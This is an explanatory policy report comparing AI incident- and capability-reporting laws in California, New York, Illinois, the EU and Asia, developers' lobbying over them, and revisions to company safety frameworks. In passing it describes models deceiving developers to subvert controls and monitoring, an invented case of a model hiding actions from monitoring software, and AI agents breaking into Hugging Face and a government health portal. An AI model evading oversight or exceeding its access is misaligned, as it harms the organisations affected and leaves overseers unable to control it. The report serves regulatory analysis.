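# Mandatory Reporting of AI Capabilities and Incidents: How Developers Respond and Which Reporting Designs Work

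## What must AI developers report, to whom, and how quickly?

Mandatory reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell the public or a government authority what those models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Until 2025, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly decided for themselves what to publish. They usually released a system card or model card with each new model, describing the tests they had run. Several also published a safety framework, a set of company rules for spotting dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them.

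California's legislature made these practices compulsory in September 2025 with a bill called SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. In SB 53's opening findings, California's lawmakers wrote that publishing a framework was already good practice in the industry, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

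The American laws cover very few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training the developer adds to an existing model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Buying an AI product does not make a business a frontier developer, according to a guide to the New York law in the National Law Review (2026), a legal news publication.

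### Capability reports and incident reports

The laws require two kinds of document, and regulators want them for different reasons.

A capability report describes what a model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and what it found. It is due at a product launch or on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It is meant to let outsiders judge a model before it hurts anyone. California's findings also cite accountability, competition and public trust. The main audience is the public, so companies post most capability reports on their websites.

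An incident report notifies an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred, and is usually due within days or hours. California's lawmakers wanted these reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond" when dangerous capabilities emerge. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of reporting. The American state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

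If a capability report comes out a month after launch, customers and researchers have spent that month using a model they know little about. An incident report that arrives a month late may come too late for the authority to limit the harm or warn other developers whose systems have the same weakness.

### Friction and data quality

Whether a reporting law works depends largely on two things that rarely appear in its text. The first is friction, meaning everything that discourages a company from reporting. Engineers and lawyers have to stop other work to write the report, and they may be unsure whether an event counts. The company may also fear that the report will be used in a lawsuit or a news story. A short form reduces some of the effort but doesn't address the fear of these consequences.

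The second is data quality, which has four parts. Complete reports cover every event they should and include the important facts about each. Prompt reports arrive while someone can still act on them. Accurate reports are true, and comparable ones describe similar things in similar terms, so an official can tell whether two companies have had the same problem.

These parts conflict. Three days after an event, a company may know that a model did something alarming but not why. A report filed then will be thin and possibly wrong. Waiting for the full investigation produces a better report, but one that is less useful as a warning. A company that fears a fine for not reporting may also file doubtful or trivial reports to protect itself, which is known as defensive over-reporting. The regulator then receives so many reports that the important ones are harder to find.

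### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft and handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

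The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, it covers basic items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty, so companies that already published one may have little extra work. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

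Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and a report tied to public release would miss that period.

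The last requirement, incident reporting, applies to frontier developers of any size. They must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same basic structure as California's law, including the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but the deadline for other incidents is 72 hours. Developers report to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with DIGIT and send it quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which under current guidance are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. According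 to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas California requires only written notice.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the third of these laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Unlike the California act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format and, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty to have a framework also starts in January 2028. The section on incident reports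 sets no later start date, so that duty should begin when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident duty in these laws is only as wide as the definition of a critical safety incident. California's and Illinois's acts give the same four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out), and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it.
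2. Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

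A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

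The weight-theft and loss-of-control categories require that someone is hurt or killed. In the catastrophic-risk category, the harm can be purely financial, though on a literal reading only at the billion-dollar scale. Only the deception category requires no harm.

This leaves out a lot. If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, the theft would not be reportable in California under the weights category. If an AI system broke out of its test environment and damaged another company's computers, that would not be reportable as loss of control unless someone was physically injured. Both count as near misses under these laws, even though they are the kind of early warning that the government needs, according to the findings. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that cause only property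 damage. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but does not extend what the company must report.

Limiting reports to a short list of grave events keeps their number low enough for an office that has never regulated AI to read every one. It also gives companies a fairly clear test, since it is usually possible to establish whether someone was injured.

The deception category is much less clear. A developer has to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive, whether it was aimed at the developer's own controls, and whether it shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, but the definition sets no baseline for measuring the increase. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, and the company that looks hardest for deception will have the most to report.

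### Discovery and reasonable belief

The trigger is the fact or state of knowledge that starts the reporting period. In California the trigger is "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not define discovery. In New York, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief trigger.

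In an invented example, a company's monitoring software flags odd behaviour on March 1 in a model that staff use internally. By March 4 engineers have logs showing that the model hid some of its actions from the software during ordinary work. On March 24 an internal review concludes that this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due on March 7. If the company dates its discovery from the end of the review, the California report is due on April 8. The two reports are then due 32 days apart, although the reporting periods differ by only 12 days.

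California might not accept that reading. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing public authorities promptly. The Attorney General could argue that the developer discovered the incident when its engineers understood the logs, even if nobody had yet classified it under the law. But the developer also has a reasonable argument, because the deception category depends on a judgement about risk, and a developer cannot easily discover such an incident before someone has made that judgement.

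The reasonable-belief trigger mostly closes that gap because it depends on the facts the company had, which a regulator can check later from logs and emails. The National Law Review advises developers to record when they learned relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. It also warns them not to assume that a report can wait for final confirmation. The drawback is that 72 hours after a reasonable belief is early, and some of those beliefs will turn out to be wrong. All three states allow amended reports, which helps, but cautious legal departments will still tend to file when in doubt.

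The reporting clock starts with the developer's knowledge in all three states, whichever trigger applies, so weak monitoring delays the duty to report or prevents it from arising. The frameworks offset this a little, because large developers must describe how they identify critical safety incidents and then follow that description.

In New York and Illinois, the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger starts when the developer "discovers" the danger, so the most urgent duty has the looser starting point. This drafting is inconsistent, but I doubt many companies would argue about the word while lives were at risk.

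In practice few companies would want to argue about the word while lives were at risk, but the drafting is inconsistent.

### The European Union

The AI Act contains two separate incident duties, and they have had different fates.

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. The Commission published this voluntary document in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show how they will meet their obligations. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical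 infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before releasing it, the European counterpart of the capability report.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the American definition, this one has no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold, and it can include discrimination. But it lacks the American deception category, so a model that tricks its developer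 without causing harm may not be covered. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2026) describes a related weakness. Herbosch writes that when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the event was reportable under the Act, but future ones may not be.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the reporting and systemic-risk obligations for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

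*Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies to a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products like medical devices. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it occurred. The report is due immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Where applicable, these periods can also start when the deployer (the organization using the system) becomes aware, so a provider could have fewer days left to report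 by the time its customer tells it about the incident.

The EU has in effect postponed Article 73, though not formally. Article 73 still became applicable on August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections hold the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They start to apply on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 has no operative category of high-risk systems to apply to. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

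The amendment also changes who receives some companies' reports. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, incident reports about that system will generally go to the AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority. A frontier developer selling its own hiring tool would then deal with the AI Office for both duties.

Guidance on Article 73 is not final either. The Act required it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. After the July 2026 amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that the final version had still not appeared, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft. The draft would settle little for frontier developers because it expressly excludes the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025).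 The Commission issued a separate reporting template for that duty in November 2025.

### China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the Asian law most similar to these. Its Article 32 applies to AI systems above a computing threshold set by decree. Their operators must assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This submission is closer to a capability report than to an incident report, and the article sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

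China has no single law on frontier models. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require providers whose services can influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Providers that find illegal content must also deal with it and report it. Under general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, network operators have at most four hours to report a relatively major incident, and one hour if it affects critical information infrastructure. These rules would apply to an AI company that suffers a breach, but they have no separate incident category for a model's own behaviour.

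### The incident duties compared

The table covers first reports of incidents only. "Large" refers to the $500 million revenue test.

| Law | Scope | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; critical safety incidents | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
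| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers; critical safety incidents | Determination, or facts establishing reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers; critical safety incidents | Facts establishing reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
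| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk; serious incidents | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in effect from December 2027) | High-risk AI systems; serious incidents | Likely causal link, with an outer limit from awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some systems | Set by member states; for systems under the AI Office, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

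The penalty column shows the widest differences. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, while a first missed incident report costs at most $1 million in any of the three states. The Illinois figures come from a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the penalties. A company of that size would hardly notice the state fines, so the accompanying lawsuit and publicity probably have more effect.

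In California, frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, as larger ones must, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York's main penalties have the same limit. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still has little revenue would therefore be legally required to report incidents but face no fine under either act for failing to do so.

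## Did developers support or resist the reporting laws?

Most large developers resisted the state reporting laws while they were bills and accepted them once governors had signed them. By late 2026 OpenAI, one of the main critics, was asking for stricter laws. Anthropic, the exception, backed California's law before it passed. Legislators cut the bills back while the companies and their trade associations lobbied, and several gaps in today's incident-reporting duties date from those months.

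### How SB 53 shrank

SB 53 was California's second attempt. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their advice about disclosure.

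OpenAI argued that California did not need its own regime. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. As the letter was worded, signing alone would have been enough. The Code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model reports but not to publish them in full, as the newsletter Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out. Under OpenAI's proposal, Californians could have lost access to much of the information that SB 53 makes public.

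Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after legislators had amended it into a much weaker bill. Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules but said AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. It wrote that the bill would formalize what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and that without a law, competition might lead companies to disclose less. Anthropic asked for more detail on safety tests and for regulators with the power to update the rules, but not for the independent audits that legislators had removed.

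Other developers lobbied mostly in private. Transformer reported that companies were making most of their complaints in Wiener's office. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among those that had warned against state legislation. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September 11, lists trade associations but no frontier developers as official opponents.

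According to that analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53*, describes the bill as it stood that summer.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone is killed or injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
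| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a dangerous-capability threshold | Reportable | Dropped |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped |
| Revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
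| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The summer text would have required developers to report, within 15 days, near misses that the final law leaves out, such as a theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt. The threshold rule would have set the same deadline for one kind of capability report. A government office would then have learned that a model had become dangerous soon after the developer did, possibly months before the model's release. The records do not show which company won which change.

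After California's governor signed the state's AI safety law, OpenAI told reporters it was "pleased" with the law's path toward harmonization with federal rules, and Meta called it "a positive step" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes a version that applied to companies spending more than $100 million on computing and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

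Governor Kathy Hochul responded to the legislature's bill with a near copy of SB 53. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators then bargained some provisions back, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They recovered the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger, and secured a new office to oversee the law. They lost the release ban and the spending test, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The spending test would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, which now escape the penalties.

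The rewrite also added requirements to New York's act. The final version requires a transparency report before each release, which the legislature's version did not. Large developers must also disclose who owns them.

OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) praised the act's alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Shared definitions were useful to developers operating in both states, even with a shorter deadline.

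### Who signed the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so companies had to take a public position on it. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. That chapter contains the incident deadlines, so xAI accepted them. The company said it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

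Signing the EU code of practice has practical advantages. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different reason for leaning toward signing. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

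Meta still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act, but it has made no promise to meet the Code's deadlines.

### What companies objected to

The objections fall into five groups: effort, secrecy, legal exposure, vagueness and duplication. The Assembly committee reprinted the fullest statement of these objections, a joint letter on SB 53 from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

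The most common complaint was that reporting would take too much effort, but this objection was the weakest when applied to the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, said the bill would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times. The joint letter called the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk unnecessary. But if Anthropic was right that leading developers already wrote most of these documents, the added work was modest.

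The associations had a better case on secrecy. They warned that the Office of Emergency Services would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign governments. A state disaster agency that holds risk assessments from every leading AI company is an obvious target. The associations also wanted developers to be able to leave out confidential material without justifying each redaction, which would have made it hard to tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

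The associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and said that a company might not know all the facts 15 days after discovering an incident. SB 53 partly addresses the last point by letting developers file an amended report later. It has no correction period. The summer version had offered 30 days for the least serious violations, but legislators dropped that provision when they replaced a tiered penalty system with a single cap. A company's own reports might also help someone sue it, because courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care, as Transformer noted.

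Hochul, Meta and the associations all complained of vagueness, and the associations called the danger test for whistleblowers "inherently subjective". But the amendments made SB 53's deception category vaguer by adding a test of "materially increased" risk.

Companies that otherwise disagreed about the laws shared an objection to duplicate requirements. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes", Nolan reported. Anthropic also used the word "patchwork" in its statement endorsing SB 53. This objection shaped New York's law more than any other.

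### The federal effort to displace state laws

The federal government has taken up the duplication argument. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also creates a litigation task force and ties some federal funding to states' enforcement of their AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A later White House policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development.

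The law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's act may be more likely than California's SB 53 to survive the argument that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders. New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and SB 53 has no such limit.

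An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the more lasting threat is an act of Congress. The large developers have wanted such an act all along. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) described OpenAI's strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. Lehane listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core, but warned against "policy creep" and said that states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

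### What changed between August and October 2026

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, about a month after its models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

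OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors of AI. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". He also wanted developers to give prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems their models had broken into.

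This last proposal covers some of what was removed from SB 53 in 2025, but the notice would go to the victim, not the state. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but said OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their AI agents, according to the Czech technology magazine Computertrends. An OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal in June. The government has since said that legislation planned for 2027 will require immediate reports of misaligned model behaviour and cyber incidents.

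### Learning from incidents, or protecting incumbents?

OpenAI says it changed its mind as its models became more capable. The August request supports this, since it targets the kind of failure the company had just had. But the shift had started earlier. Lehane's July post, which does not mention Hugging Face, already supported incident reports and audits.

The rival explanation is that large companies like rules that smaller ones cannot afford. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, says monitoring requirements could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI (2025) made much the same point a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." One remedy under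 discussion is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, but the commentary newsletter AI Central says developers who release their model weights have no central organization in which to embed them.

OpenAI may have changed its position because complying with reporting rules would now add less to its costs. By August 2026 it had begun building stronger monitoring and security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would add little to that spending and would make its rivals pay as well. The wish to hold off competitors does not explain the change on its own, because OpenAI was already an incumbent in 2025, with the same reason to want expensive rules, and it lobbied against them.

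The moat argument is weak for reporting alone. Training a model above the 10^26 threshold costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, pointed out to Nolan. Developers below the $500 million revenue line have to publish only a basic transparency report and report the most serious incidents. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The moat argument is stronger for monitoring and audits, which cost more, particularly if computing gets cheaper and more companies cross an unchanged threshold.

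Self-interest is easier to see in the push for a single national law. Transformer reported in 2025 that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suspected the company mainly wanted to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI's support for several state bills in 2026 suggests that it was not simply trying to reduce their number. But OpenAI and Anthropic have consistently preferred federal rules, which could either add to the states' requirements or replace them. If Congress adopted California's definitions and deadline and overrode all other state rules, developers would no longer have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline or pay for Illinois's yearly audits.

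## What have developers filed since the laws took effect?

When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had a safety framework online. All six have since revised theirs or added another. These frameworks are public, as are the system cards released with new models. The EU's Model Reports and California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk go to officials and are not published.

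Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. The disclosures also give lawmakers better information for writing later rules.

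The Carnegie report is a guide for the officials who must make such laws work. Its 13 writers discuss which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One writer has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

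If the law is meant to produce evidence, a filing succeeds only if an outsider could use it to judge a model or hold the company to a promise.

### Who published what, and when

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI posted a new version of its framework on December 30. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, written for the new laws, on May 28, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then, critics judged the company by its older Preparedness Framework.

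*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the best comparison of the frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | Framework on January 1, 2026 | Main revision in 2026 | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
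|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2; Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | New version, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
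| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework, May | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| xAI | Version of December 30, 2025 | New version, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI weakened more commitments than they strengthened, while Google DeepMind and Meta did the reverse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, was harsher in its July AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+, and the institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

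Counting commitments can't settle that disagreement because it gives each one the same weight. Meta added 57 commitments, but it also dropped its rule against releasing models in its "high" risk category and now allows their release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. That change probably matters more than most of the additions.

### Which dangers, and how precise the thresholds are

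Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, both written for the new laws, cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage by the AI itself or loss of control over it. Both also cover harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, for which Anthropic added early risk tiers in March 2026. Manipulation falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the companies probably include it because both have also signed the EU's Code of Practice.

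The filings cover more risks than the testing behind them does. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation, and that its tiers for loss of control are exploratory except those for AI self-improvement. It prioritizes biological testing and says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These admissions help readers see which parts of a capability report to trust least.

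The thresholds are mostly described in words, not numbers. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework mentions preset performance levels that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not list them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same weakness across the industry, where frameworks typically lack the numerical risk thresholds that regulators use in aviation and nuclear power.

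Some companies have replaced specific numbers with general language. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates". xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026 it replaced that modest limit with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable.

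This also limits SB 53's redaction rules, which require a company to describe and justify its redactions but don't cover numbers it never wrote down.

### Changes that companies did not announce

SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu studied how much a reader could learn from such explanations without comparing the two versions line by line. The study covered eight revisions, some older than the law, for which the developer had published some explanation. The revisions contained 392 material changes in total.

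For 30% of the changes, the company gave no indication in its account that anything had changed. For another 34%, it named the general area but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it dropped the doubling figure. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

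There is no sign that SB 53 has helped so far. Companies left 60% of changes without a clear announcement in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to say that the law made no difference, but they show that companies can publish explanations under it and still not announce most changes clearly.

Zhu's figures need some caution. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and all the independent checks came from language models. Agreement was good on which changes were material, but weaker on whether an announcement was clear or vague. The headline finding that three-quarters of changes weakened a commitment excludes new commitments, and the share falls to a little under half when they are included. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be proudest of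 their additions.

The proposed remedy is to require companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing every edit would provide most of this information, and a company that has both versions can produce one in minutes.

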